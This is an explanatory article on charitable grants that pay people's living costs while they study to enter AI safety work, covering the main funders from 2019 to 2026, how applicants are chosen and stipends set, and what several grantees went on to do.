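# Grants for self-study as a way into AI safety work

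## What the grants are and who has paid for them

An upskilling grant is money from a charitable fund that covers a person's living costs while they study or build skills. Recipients usually plan the study themselves. Since 2019, funders have made these grants in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. A typical applicant is a software engineer or recent science graduate who wants to stop working for some months, learn machine learning and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and then find a job in AI safety.

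For most of that time the money came from two funders, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Open Philanthropy. The LTFF, which was supported by donors, made small grants from 2017 until 2026, many of them to individuals. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking body of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a far larger funder. BlueDot Impact, a British organisation best known for its AI safety courses, has since become a large funder too.

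### An early grant, and its neighbours

In March 2019 the LTFF gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study modern AI techniques and AI safety before starting a PhD in machine learning. In the application, excerpted in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), Lummis proposed a self-directed plan to work through standard textbooks on deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), write the best-known algorithms from scratch and read the alignment literature. The plan also included a safety reading group at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and a public index of safety papers.

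A research grant, unlike a self-study grant, pays for a stated piece of work by someone who can already do it. The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the LTFF's awards from January 2022 to April 2023, including $180,000 to John Wentworth for a year of research on his theory of natural abstraction. A scholarship pays for a course or degree that somebody else designed, and the same list includes $63,259 for a PhD in "Safe and Trusted AI". A structured programme gives the participant a timetable, peers and usually a mentor, and the funder often pays the organisers. In June 2022 the LTFF gave $316,000 to MATS, then called SERI MATS, which paired junior alignment researchers with established ones for eight weeks.

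Awards often fit more than one of these categories. In August 2019 the LTFF gave Jess Whittlestone $75,080 to research AI policy "while skilling up in technical ML", according to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019). In 2022 it paid an academic philosopher $60,000 for a year of research and upskilling, and another grantee $4,400 to study one branch of alignment theory before starting at MATS. The fund's lawyers asked for a note on upskilling grants in the 2023 report. The note describes the grants as paying people "to research issues like AI alignment" so that they learn more or change career, wording that treats study as a kind of research.

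By a rough count, about thirty of the 275 or so awards that Bergal and colleagues listed publicly for those sixteen months have "upskilling", "independent study" or something similar in their one-line descriptions. Together they were worth about $850,000, or about 8% of the listed money, and at least ten of them were for research as well. The real share is probably higher, because a description like "Support to work on technical AI alignment research" can cover months of reading. Even so, most of the money in the fund's headline totals went to other things.

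### The case for paying people to study

Part of the case for these grants was that newcomers had few other ways into the field. Caleb Parikh, who later led the LTFF, recalled in the 2023 report that when MATS began there were very few openings for junior people to try alignment research. Many of these were informal mentorships, which people arranged through cold emails or after meeting someone at a conference. Degrees in machine learning were plentiful, but they taught people to make AI systems more capable. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the Lummis grant (fund managers assess applications and recommend which to pay), worried that a conventional academic path could push people straight into capabilities research, which he considered harmful on balance. He thought time for self-study could be "exceptionally important" for someone starting out in alignment.

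In August 2019 Alex Zhu, another LTFF manager, recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn, a former mathematics olympiad medallist, to spend a year improving "various technical skills", arguing that Lynn would do more good this way than by finishing an undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job. In the same round, Joar Skalse received $10,000 to learn machine learning so as to begin productive safety research sooner.

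A person with rent to pay and no savings cannot stop work for six months to study, so without grants the field would draw its newcomers from those who already have money. Habryka made a related point in 2019 about a researcher between jobs. He wrote that someone with little savings soon has to optimise everything for short-term income instead of building skills and working out what went wrong in the last job.

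The shortage of entry routes has since eased. When EA Funds launched a successor to the LTFF in 2026, it said the field had plenty of ways to develop people, and it listed upskilling grants among them, along with fellowships and courses. The savings argument does not go out of date in the same way, but it only supports paying people's living costs. It doesn't establish whether they should study alone or in a programme that also pays a stipend.

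### From small awards to the boom of 2022

The first awards were tentative. Lummis's grant was the smallest in a round that distributed $875,150, and Habryka wrote that he probably felt less confident about it than about any other grant he had recommended. He was comfortable checking it less because the sum was small. The LTFF later replaced its fixed rounds with applications at any time, and EA Funds advertised that it would fund student scholarships and career exploration, among other things, with grants as low as $1,000.

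Open Philanthropy opened a programme for individuals in 2020. *Early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future* said the support would come "primarily in the form of funding for graduate study", with some room for other ways of building a career. In February 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded about $1.77 million over two years (*Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, 2021). A year later, it awarded about $4.83 million, also over two years (*Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, 2022). Neither total is broken down into self-study and tuition.

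Open Philanthropy later renamed the programme career development and transition funding (CDTF) and opened it to people later in their careers. It also added independent study to its published list of what it would support, which it said it had already been funding in practice. One of its examples of a suitable applicant is close to a pure case for an upskilling grant: a recent physics PhD who wants six months to work through a self-guided machine learning curriculum and try some projects in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Open Philanthropy still expected a large share of the money to go to graduate study.

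The LTFF grew fastest in 2022. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *December 2021* that it distributed $2.08 million to 34 grantees in the second half of 2021. Over the next sixteen months it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants of all kinds. That is roughly twice as much money and more than three times as many grants per month, and the average grant fell from about $61,000 to about $37,000. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022. Open Philanthropy, the other main funder, supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

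The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became the third payer that February. It gave more than a hundred outsiders budgets to make grants from, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by June these "regrantors" had made over 30 grants for talent development and career transitions, of between $1,450 and $175,000. They had also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research and study, mostly in AI safety. The labels are loose here too, since two of the three career grants that the fund gave as examples were for alignment research.

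### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

FTX failed in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments (quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). People who had left jobs or turned down offers because they were promised a grant could end up with no job and no grant.

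Open Philanthropy first responded by pausing most of its own new grants aimed at the long-term future while it reconsidered its standards, which it expected to take about a month. It then invited applications from people whose FTX money had never arrived, and from people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It warned that its bar was rising and that a sizeable fraction of applicants might not meet it. It eventually recommended $753,162 for the career transition plans of affected grantees. That sum covers only individuals, because Open Philanthropy recorded its help to organisations elsewhere, and it does not show how many of those individuals were studying on their own.

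The LTFF had less to give away as well. At the end of 2022 it raised its funding bar, the lowest rating at which it would fund an application. It estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In July 2023 it held about $993,000 in reserves after spending roughly $1 million a month that spring, and it put the weakest 40% or so of the grants above its bar on hold. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants over that period. That is about $490,000 a month, compared with $760,000 in the boom. The fund accepted 19.3% of applications, down from 37.4% previously.

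### What the totals cover

Over its whole life the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each on average. This includes money for conferences, podcasts, doctoral students, new organisations and established researchers, as well as some biosecurity and forecasting work. If the rough count for 2022 and early 2023 held throughout, the fund spent a few million dollars on explicit self-study, though that is a guess from one period.

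Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists $7,486,651 in CDTF awards from 2022 to 2025, which is the best figure for the other main funder. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money. The total covers everything the programme supports, including degrees and work on biological risks as well as AI. It is unclear whether it includes any of the $4.83 million from February 2022, so adding the two could count some money twice.

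### The funders in 2026

EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that the LTFF was closing. Its managers had decided to step back, and Parikh, speaking mainly for himself, explained why in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others made grants in AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 several funders had high-volume programmes, including some for career transitions. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking gives anyone the deep knowledge of a field needed to back unfashionable ideas. The LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their week on other work, which now seemed more valuable to them.

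The remaining reason directly concerns upskilling grants. The LTFF operated within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and some of the grants Parikh was keenest on were legally awkward for the charity, including grants to individuals rather than organisations. He wrote that most of what the fund did caused no trouble, but that over time he found himself limiting the grants he would consider to fit the charity's constraints.

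The managers allocated about $2.8 million, three quarters of the remaining money, to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had recently started. Evaluators on the platform rank the applications, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. Individuals can apply, and the LTFF forwarded its open applications where the applicant had agreed. The other $0.9 million or so was initial funding for the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which EA Funds launched the same day with a new full-time team under Lowe Lundin.

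TAIF accepts individuals and lists training for researchers within its scope, with grants typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. A person who wants to study for six months can therefore still apply. Their chances are unclear, though, because the fund was founded on the argument that the field now lacks organisations more than it lacks ways of training people. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* describes it as a successor to the LTFF with a similar remit and a different team, which the donor-advising charity has not yet evaluated.

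BlueDot has taken over much of the LTFF's former role. Its Career Transition Grants pay $20,000 to $200,000 to people working full-time on a move into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* reports 84 grants so far totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. The total is close to what the LTFF paid out for all purposes in the eleven months to March 2024. BlueDot also offers Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, which can cover time and living costs for learning. The first 77 totaled just over $50,000 and went mostly to computing costs, according to BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* now lists 1,362 awards totaling $4.3 million. The average is near $3,200, so few can have supported anyone for long.

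BlueDot's idea of a good transition is quite different from the Lummis plan. An earlier version of BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* named upskilling as a purpose but told applicants to plan on meeting people, trying short projects and applying for roles, not on "six months alone with a laptop." The current version asks for milestones and outputs, and treats a missing skill as one of several problems a grant might solve. It also generally rules out paying for a master's or a PhD, which Open Philanthropy's programme was set up to fund.

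That programme is still open. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced in *Career development and transition funding* that BlueDot would help evaluate its applications "for the next several weeks", though Coefficient Giving would still make the final decisions. The wording suggests a temporary arrangement, but while it lasted, anyone who applied to both BlueDot and Coefficient Giving had some of the same people judging both applications. The LTFF, for years the obvious third place to try, closed that summer.

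## How applicants are chosen and stipends are set

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had received a few LTFF grants, wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) for people who wanted to do the same. The guide sent many readers to the LTFF, which he considered the best funder for that kind of work. He warned that nobody at the fund had endorsed his advice.

Wentworth thought the most common mistake among newcomers was having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment were, or how their own work would help remove them. He recommended two questions, adapted from ones the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask his lunch companions at Bell Labs: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of applicants who could answer both clearly got funding, though he added that people could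 also succeed without such answers.

The applicant then has to convince a fund manager. Wentworth relayed Habryka's rough model, in which a successful applicant for alignment research usually had one of three things: an application that made their understanding and plan obvious, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. Convincing applications were rare. Many people wrote as if for an academic committee, and Habryka wished they would write as if they were emailing him about their plans. Wentworth expected most newcomers to succeed through public writing, and told them to explain both their strategy and the reasoning behind it.

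This advice was about research grants, though, and Wentworth wrote it for people who wanted to set their own research agenda and already had the technical skills, which he thought probably meant graduate-level education. He also expected them to read, settle on a strategy and publish a few posts without pay before they applied. He had left a data science job in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later, but he thought someone with his background and a clear aim could get one in a few months. One commenter on the post had blogged about alignment for about a year, while working full-time and raising children, before applying to the LTFF. The fund rejected the application but explained what was missing, and another funder made an offer some months later.

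### What the funders ask for

The LTFF's written criteria were looser than Wentworth's advice. According to Bergal and colleagues, the fund wanted people who were starting their careers, were considering a change or already had several years' experience, which covers almost everyone. Applicants had to show that they had the skills for the work or study they proposed. Those who wanted time to build skills generally also had to show a strong interest in a priority area such as AI risk. Applicants could meet both requirements through past experience or credentials, or through an application that was remarkable enough or showed that they knew the field.

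An application to Coefficient Giving's CDTF programme consists mainly of a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and academic transcripts. Applicants must explain how the study would help them enter a particular career and how that career could reduce catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving accepts that the plan may well fail, but it wants evidence that the applicant has thought about it critically and in reasonable detail. Staff may consult outside advisers, sometimes hold a short video interview, and aim to decide within six weeks.

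The funder also considers whether its money would make a difference. It looks for people who can't otherwise find enough funding, or whose existing funding comes with serious restrictions. It may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support elsewhere. The published criteria mention other sources of support but not the applicant's own savings.

For its Career Transition Grant, BlueDot Impact puts more weight on what the applicant has already done. It wants "evidence that you are already moving", meaning recent action and not just an intention to enter the field. Research, writing, policy work and organising all count, as does strong similar work in another field. The form takes about 45 minutes. Staff first check whether a different grant would suit the applicant better. If the application looks promising, they may read a work sample, ask a follow-up question or contact a reference.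 They interview some applicants, and usually decide within about two weeks. BlueDot is less strict than Coefficient Giving about whether the grant must make a difference. Applicants may be able to make the move without it, but they have to say what the money would change, such as letting them start sooner or try something more ambitious.

### Scores and the funding bar

Each application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) went to a fund manager, who scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above its threshold. When one manager was very keen on a grant and the others were neutral, the fund leaned towards funding it. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) gives the threshold as 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by that August. It peaked around September 2023, and Zhang and colleagues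 report that by spring 2024 it was back to roughly its level of early 2023.

The average was often based on few scores. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session that fund manager Linchuan Zhang hosted, one manager said that a single person evaluated the vast majority of applications before the chair gave them a quick check. Another said that two or three people usually evaluated each application.

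From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections (applications it turned down without a full evaluation). These rates imply that it desk-rejected about a quarter of applications. Over the next eleven months, it desk-rejected a smaller share, about 19%, but accepted only 23.7% of the rest. So the fund had become much choosier about serious applications, and a rise in hopeless ones can't explain the lower acceptance rate. These figures cover every kind of grant, and the rate for self-study alone could have been higher or lower.

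Under the bar of 2.5, raised from 2.0, the fund would have turned down 28% of its earlier 2022 grants, and some people seeking money to study fell between the two bars. Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a final-year undergraduate or recent graduate of an Ivy League or similar university, with some signs of interest and above-average ability but nothing exceptional. This person might want to take an AI safety course, or to read and think for long enough to work out which catastrophic risks matter most. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would fall just above the old bar and a bit below the new one, so the same person could have won a grant in October 2022 but been turned down in December.

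Cost and track record mattered too. Zhang and Parikh made up representative applications to show donors what their money would fund. One was for a four-month stipend of $7,500 for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety, which they would probably fund even with only about $1 million to spend in six months. Another was for $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to spend a year on a new research area, after an earlier upskilling grant had produced no substantial results. This application would qualify only under the old funding bar of 2.0.

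Half of the applicants in the 2022–23 period heard back within 29 days, but some waited much longer. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) gives a mean of 54 days across the fund's whole history. Bergal, who was stepping down as chair, blamed both herself and the fund's structure, in which managers generally worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs while applications multiplied.

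### Setting the stipend

The LTFF often paid new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Parikh described the method in an appendix to the 2023 payout report. A manager estimated what a company would pay the applicant for similar work in the place where they planned to live, and compared 70% of that with the amount requested. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered adjusting the grant, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

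For an applicant who could earn $120,000 a year in industry, a six-month grant at 70% of that rate would be $42,000, compared with $60,000 in salary. A grantee also has to pay for things that an employer often covers, such as health insurance and part of the payroll tax. Habryka thought self-employed people should get roughly 20–40% more to make up for this. If the right figure is 30%, the grant is worth about $32,300 in salary, or about 54% of what the industry job would have paid. Across his full range, it is worth between 50% and 58%.

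Not everyone agrees that self-employment costs more. In the Long-Term Future Fund's (2020) public question session, an American commenter calculated that joining an institute would leave them slightly worse off than working independently. The commenter noted that self-employment tax roughly equals the employer's and employee's payroll taxes combined. But the salary in a job offer leaves out the employer's share, so someone comparing a grant with that salary still needs to adjust for it.

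Actual awards varied widely. The table lists some six-month grants from the 2022–23 payout report for study or a mix of study and research. The last column shows the yearly industry salary each grant would imply if the fund had paid exactly 70% of it for full-time work.

| Purpose of the six-month grant | Award | Implied industry salary |
|---|---|---|
| Self-study of machine learning and its links with neuroscience | $4,524 | $13,000 |
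| Full-time study and alignment research, plus starting a group in Buenos Aires | $6,000 | $17,000 |
| Study of maths, machine learning and alignment, plus non-profit projects | $14,136 | $40,000 |
| AI safety study and research projects | $26,150 | $75,000 |
| Self-study and collaboration with researchers | $50,000 | $143,000 |
| Further study of machine learning | $55,000 | $157,000 |
| A published curriculum and a project, to move into technical AI safety | $65,000 | $186,000 |

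The largest of these is about fourteen times the smallest. Local wages explain some of the gap, and the $4,524 was a "budget" that may never have been meant as a full income. The method probably explains some of it too. A manager who readily cut high requests but seldom raised low ones would give small grants to people who asked for little, so applicants benefited from knowing the going rate. Managers also departed from the rule for high and low earners. One guest manager said that someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70% of it, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get all of it or more.

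Applicants to Coefficient Giving and BlueDot propose their own budgets, and neither funder's programme page gives a formula.

### Insiders and outsiders

In a comment on Bergal's post, a former LTFF manager criticized how the fund selected applicants. The commenter wrote that managers had very little time, so they relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions, and applicants they knew of were much more likely to get money. By this account, managers found it easy to support effective altruists and rationalists (the community around the forum LessWrong) but were much less likely to notice promising people outside those circles. The former manager had left for other reasons but gave these problems as a reason for not coming back.

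A reference can strengthen an application. In a published assessment from 2023, Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to spend six months on interpretability research. Larsen liked Bloom's early results and his write-up of them. He also cited a referee who ranked Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a machine learning engineering course. Someone who had produced the same results alone would not have had that referee.

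The applicant pool also leaned towards insiders. During the 2023 question session, a manager estimated that 50–60% of the top 200 or so applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, 10–15% through AI safety and effective altruism programmes, and fewer than 5% through online searches. These figures don't show whether managers marked outsiders down. Finding that out would require comparing acceptance rates for applicants the managers knew and those they didn't.

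The funder replies that anyone could apply. When EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure, Parikh described the fund as a place where people could apply at any time, "without needing an introduction". Managers also said in 2023 that they wanted more applicants from outside Western Europe and the English-speaking countries, and that few people from those places had applied.

The former manager's complaint was about how managers judge applications, which an open form doesn't change. That manager proposed hiring full-time managers with more time and less expertise. EA Funds has since given the LTFF's successor, TAIF, a full-time head and is hiring a second full-time grantmaker, though it still wants someone who knows the field well.

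BlueDot Impact tells applicants for its smaller Rapid Grants that they have a better chance if they have taken or helped run one of its courses, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. It can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, while Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country.

### Unpaid groundwork

Upskilling grants were meant to let people study without relying on savings. Requiring recent work from applicants partly defeats that purpose, because they have to do the work before they receive any money, and some have less free time on evenings and weekends than others. Funders have a reason to ask for it, since prior experience does seem to predict how grantees fare.

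Relevant achievements in an ordinary job can count in an application to BlueDot, and people without a work sample may still apply if they point to other evidence. In principle, someone could also use a Rapid Grant to produce the evidence a Career Transition Grant requires. The Rapid Grant application takes about 15 minutes and a decision takes about five days, but the average award is so small that most people would have to work quickly.

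The LTFF was more willing to fund unproven people. In the 2020 session, its managers said that employers avoid risky hires because firing people is bad for morale, so someone who might be excellent often doesn't get a job. A grant could give that person time to build a portfolio. One manager called this "bridge" funding for people just short of the hiring bar who would probably reach it within a few years. TAIF also says it will tolerate failure, but it is mainly interested in new organisations.

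Slow decisions are hardest on the same applicants. When EA Funds launched TAIF, it noted that people who can't get funding in time may have to choose a PhD or a secure job that does less good. In 2023 a critic writing from the applicants' side pointed out that the LTFF still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, which it often failed to do, and a manager apologised. Rejected applicants could reapply with a stronger case, but the fund rarely told them what had been wrong with their first application.

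### Whether generous stipends attract the wrong people

Habryka worried about what he called "grifter problems", meaning people who apply because they expect little supervision and think they can get away with little visible progress. His compromise was the 70% rule, which kept grants high enough that talented people wouldn't all go into industry, but low enough that industry still paid better. Parikh defended the sums on similar grounds, writing that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and that a grant comes without an office, health insurance or much security.

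However, the discount only deters people who could get the industry job. Someone with no offers is choosing between $42,000 and nothing. For such applicants, the fund had to rely on its manager's judgement of their ability and on any checks after the award.

The managers disagreed about unusually high requests. Some arguments were about getting the most good from each grant, others about fairness between grantees or the idea that funder and grantee should make similar sacrifices. After FTX collapsed, Habryka was undecided about whether the LTFF should cut stipends substantially, and accept losing some talent, to cope better with funding shocks. Lower stipends would probably put off some opportunists, but they would also favour applicants with savings.

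## What grantees do with the time and where they end up

In June 2022, the LTFF approved a grant for Jay Bailey, a software engineer in Australia, to study for six months. Bailey had a computer science degree with little mathematics in it and three and a half years in industry, some of them at Amazon, but almost no background in machine learning, having finished half of an online course in spare time. Bailey planned to look for work afterwards as a research engineer, someone who builds and runs experiments for a research team.

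Bailey agonised for days over how much to ask for, then gave the fund three options: 50%, 75% and 100% of what contracting paid at the time. The fund chose 75%, slightly above its usual 70%, and added a budget for tutors and computing. Bergal and colleagues list the award as $79,120. Bailey's account gives no total, so the amount can only be checked roughly. If the whole award had been six months' pay at 75%, contracting would have paid about $211,000 a year. The true figure must be lower, because some of the money went to tutors and computing, and a lower figure is plausible for a senior contractor. This check assumes that the fund converted the sum from Australian dollars, the currency Bailey applied in, before listing it.

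### Five months of study

Over five months, Bailey took a first course in linear algebra, studied some probability and calculus (the calculus "poorly", by Bailey's own assessment), and worked through an introductory alignment course with a discussion group. Bailey also reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, finished about three quarters of a machine learning bootcamp's curriculum, and built a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, from scratch. According to the *Writing* section of Bailey's website, Bailey's explainer on one of the reinforcement learning algorithms became teaching material for an online version of ARENA.

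*Progress report 1 interpretability experiments and learning* describes the first experiments of a grantee who was moving from data science to interpretability with LTFF money. The grantee took a transformer from a tutorial, deleted half of it so that it resembled GPT-2, and trained it to predict the twentieth word of a Wikipedia article from the first nineteen.

The grant paid for only part of what Bailey achieved in those months. Bailey's first original research, on language models, and a second alignment course took place during the early training phase of MATS, which paid its own stipend. Bailey therefore did not count that time towards the grant and planned to make up six to eight weeks of study later. That leaves 18 to 20 weeks that the LTFF paid for. Bailey had hoped for 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, or at most 400 hours in total.

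Bailey often felt that little was getting done each week, but had more trouble knowing what to study. Bailey had expected to need a full linear algebra course before touching PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, and learned otherwise by showing the plan to people at AI labs and at AI Safety Support, a group that helped newcomers. Halfway through, Bailey dropped a planned deep dive into reinforcement learning and switched to transformers. The switch was easy because the application had left part of the time unassigned. Bailey doubted that MATS would have offered a place without it.

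In a sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey describes getting little done at MATS. Projects were not ready when the scholars arrived, and Bailey spent some of the wait practising mathematics, a weakness, although engineering was Bailey's strength. Bailey then moved into interpretability and accepted six more months of funding to work with Joseph Bloom, the ARENA graduate whom the LTFF also funded, but found interpretability research a poor fit. The collaboration eventually worked when Bailey took on the engineering tasks that Bloom kept putting off. Around the end of 2023, about a year and a half after the first award, Bailey took a job with the British government's AI task force.

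Counting only the first grant would therefore understate the cost of this career change, which also required a MATS place and a second period of funding. Bailey had planned to leave the field after failing to find a job and being turned down for funding twice.

### Leaving the field

Richard Möhn published *I'm leaving AI alignment* in March 2020, after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in southern Japan. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, rather than a grantmaking fund, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn settled on $5,000 a month. He implemented an alignment proposal in software, listed 23 possible research projects, chose one and ran experiments. He also studied the basics of machine learning for the third time. Christiano did not renew the funding, and the LTFF and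 the EA Foundation Fund, another effective altruist funder, both turned him down.

Möhn didn't blame the funders. He wrote that his results weren't obviously good enough and that he hadn't built relationships with people who could have persuaded fund managers of his potential. Living far from the research hubs made that harder, and he missed the best chances to travel. He was accepted to an AI Safety Camp in Toronto but couldn't find the money to support himself during it.

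Within a year, he changed his mind about what he should have done differently. Two weeks after publishing, he thought his biggest mistake was chasing results and jobs from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning machine learning properly. By December he thought projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area, so that each built on the last. The first view favours an upskilling grant and the second a research grant, but one person's experience isn't enough to tell which is right.

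He may not have left for good. He coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp, and a note beside the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* directs readers to projects "we're sponsoring" through Ashgro, a charity that handles accounts and staffing for AI safety projects. If that is his current work, a survey in 2020 would have counted him as having left the field, even though he works in it today.

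### The successes that a funder chose

Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients of CDTF grants, all of whom now work on AI risks or closely related problems. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft and used the grant mainly for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London, with a summer of study beforehand. She later joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests AI models before release. Robi Rahman, who was finishing a master's in data science, spent four months on part-time self-study and internships. He went on to the research group Epoch AI and then to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cecil Abungu spent a year moving from constitutional law into AI governance, mostly at two research institutes, and later received a second grant for a PhD.

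Bryce Cai's grant looked most like a typical self-study grant. He had co-founded a biology software company and planned to spend three to six months working through introductory projects in AI safety. Then SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, and he dropped the study plan. As an intern he developed tests of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and he now works there full-time on biosecurity evaluations and safeguards for AI models. So none of the four grantees spent the whole grant studying alone. For Cai, the most useful thing about the money may have been that he was free to drop his original plan.

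These four cases show that good outcomes happen, but not how often, because the funder picked them and does not say how the other grantees fared. Bailey's and Möhn's accounts have a milder version of the same problem, since people who write publicly about their careers are probably unusual in other ways too.

### An outside evaluation of the early grants

A success rate needs a list of grants that nobody has filtered by outcome. Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, came close to this in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which covers the LTFF's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, mostly without contacting them, and judged whether the project had met expectations at least two years on. Five grants worth $195,000 were left out because of a possible conflict of interest. The other 23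 came out like this:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere mentions a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is lower than the table implies. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received 40% of the money. That rate counts the six grants with very little information as failures. It rises to 65% (11 of 17) if we exclude them and 74% (17 of 23) if we assume they all succeeded. The six received more than a third of the money, so the result depends heavily on how they turned out. Sempere at first took silence as a bad sign, but followed up on some of these cases and found that grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

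"Success" here also means success relative to expectations, which differed from grant to grant. Sempere published two of the assessments in full. One concerns Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. His average audience rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000, which beat expectations, but Sempere added that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. The other concerns a community centre in Moscow and relies on its founder's own report.

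The evaluation has an even bigger limitation for self-study, because only one of the grants was for upskilling. The 48% mostly describes videos, conferences, research projects and community centres. A person studying for six months may also leave less evidence online than any of these, so a search like Sempere's would tend to put self-study in the bottom row of the table.

Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. Sempere thought this pointed to a model in which people first work for free, show that they can do the work and then get paid, though this has drawbacks. The finding suggests that upskilling grants will fail more often, because they go to people who can't yet show that they can do the work. But these grants may not be worse value, since experienced grantees would be more likely to manage without the money.

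### What would have happened anyway

A grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what the grantee would have done without it (the counterfactual). Even if every grantee found a good job in AI safety, the funder wouldn't know what its money had achieved, because fund managers try to pick capable and motivated people, who often find a way into the field without a grant.

Cai estimates that without the grant his move into AI safety "would have been delayed by several months". If so, the grant added several months to his work in the field, and he would have done the rest anyway. Abungu says only that he would probably have had to take other work to pay for his PhD, which could have made the doctorate slower or worse.

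A simple model can estimate how much work a grant adds to the field. Suppose a grantee will work in the field for *T* years. Without the grant, there is a probability *p* that they would have entered anyway, *d* years later, and otherwise they would never have entered. The grant then adds, on average, *pd* + (1 − *p*)*T* years of work. If the grantee was certain to enter half a year later without the grant, the gain is half a year. If there was instead a one in ten chance that they would never have entered, and they stay for ten years, the gain is 0.45 + 1, or 1.45 years. That small chance accounts for more than two thirds of the total. These numbers are invented, but for most plausible numbers, the value of a grant depends mainly on how often it determines whether someone enters the field at all, which is the hardest thing to find out afterwards.

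The sum also leaves out the other candidates for a grantee's job. If someone nearly as good would otherwise have taken it, the field gains only the difference between the two. This matters more when many qualified people compete for a few jobs than when employers struggle to fill posts.

More funders mean that more people can study, but also that an applicant rejected by one fund is more likely to find the money elsewhere. EA Funds noted that several funders now award career transition grants in volume, so whether someone gets six months of study would depend less on any single fund in 2026 than in 2019, when Lummis had few places to apply.

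### Self-study, programmes and jobs

Thomas Larsen, who assessed Bloom's application for the LTFF, wrote that without the grant Bloom would look for money elsewhere and, failing that, try for a research engineering job at an AI safety organisation. Larsen encouraged him to apply for those jobs, because he thought working at an organisation was "generally more productive than independent research". He still recommended the grant because he thought the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one, and that paying him to work alone was much better than losing him. On this view, whether to fund independent work depends on how likely the applicant is to get a job at an organisation.

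Wentworth's case for independence concerns a different sort of person, who has their own view of the main obstacles to alignment and may find that no employer is working on them. Habryka gave a version of this argument when he recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher whose research directions he had mostly found unpromising. Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work he was already sure was valuable. A manager would find it harder than a grantmaker to fund research they didn't believe in.

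But Turner had years of research behind him. Someone still learning to train a neural network has no unfashionable research agenda to protect, and gains less from being left alone. Bailey's experience fits Larsen's view better. Much of the benefit of the study period came from tutors, outside feedback and a discussion group, and the later project went well once Bloom was assigning the tasks.

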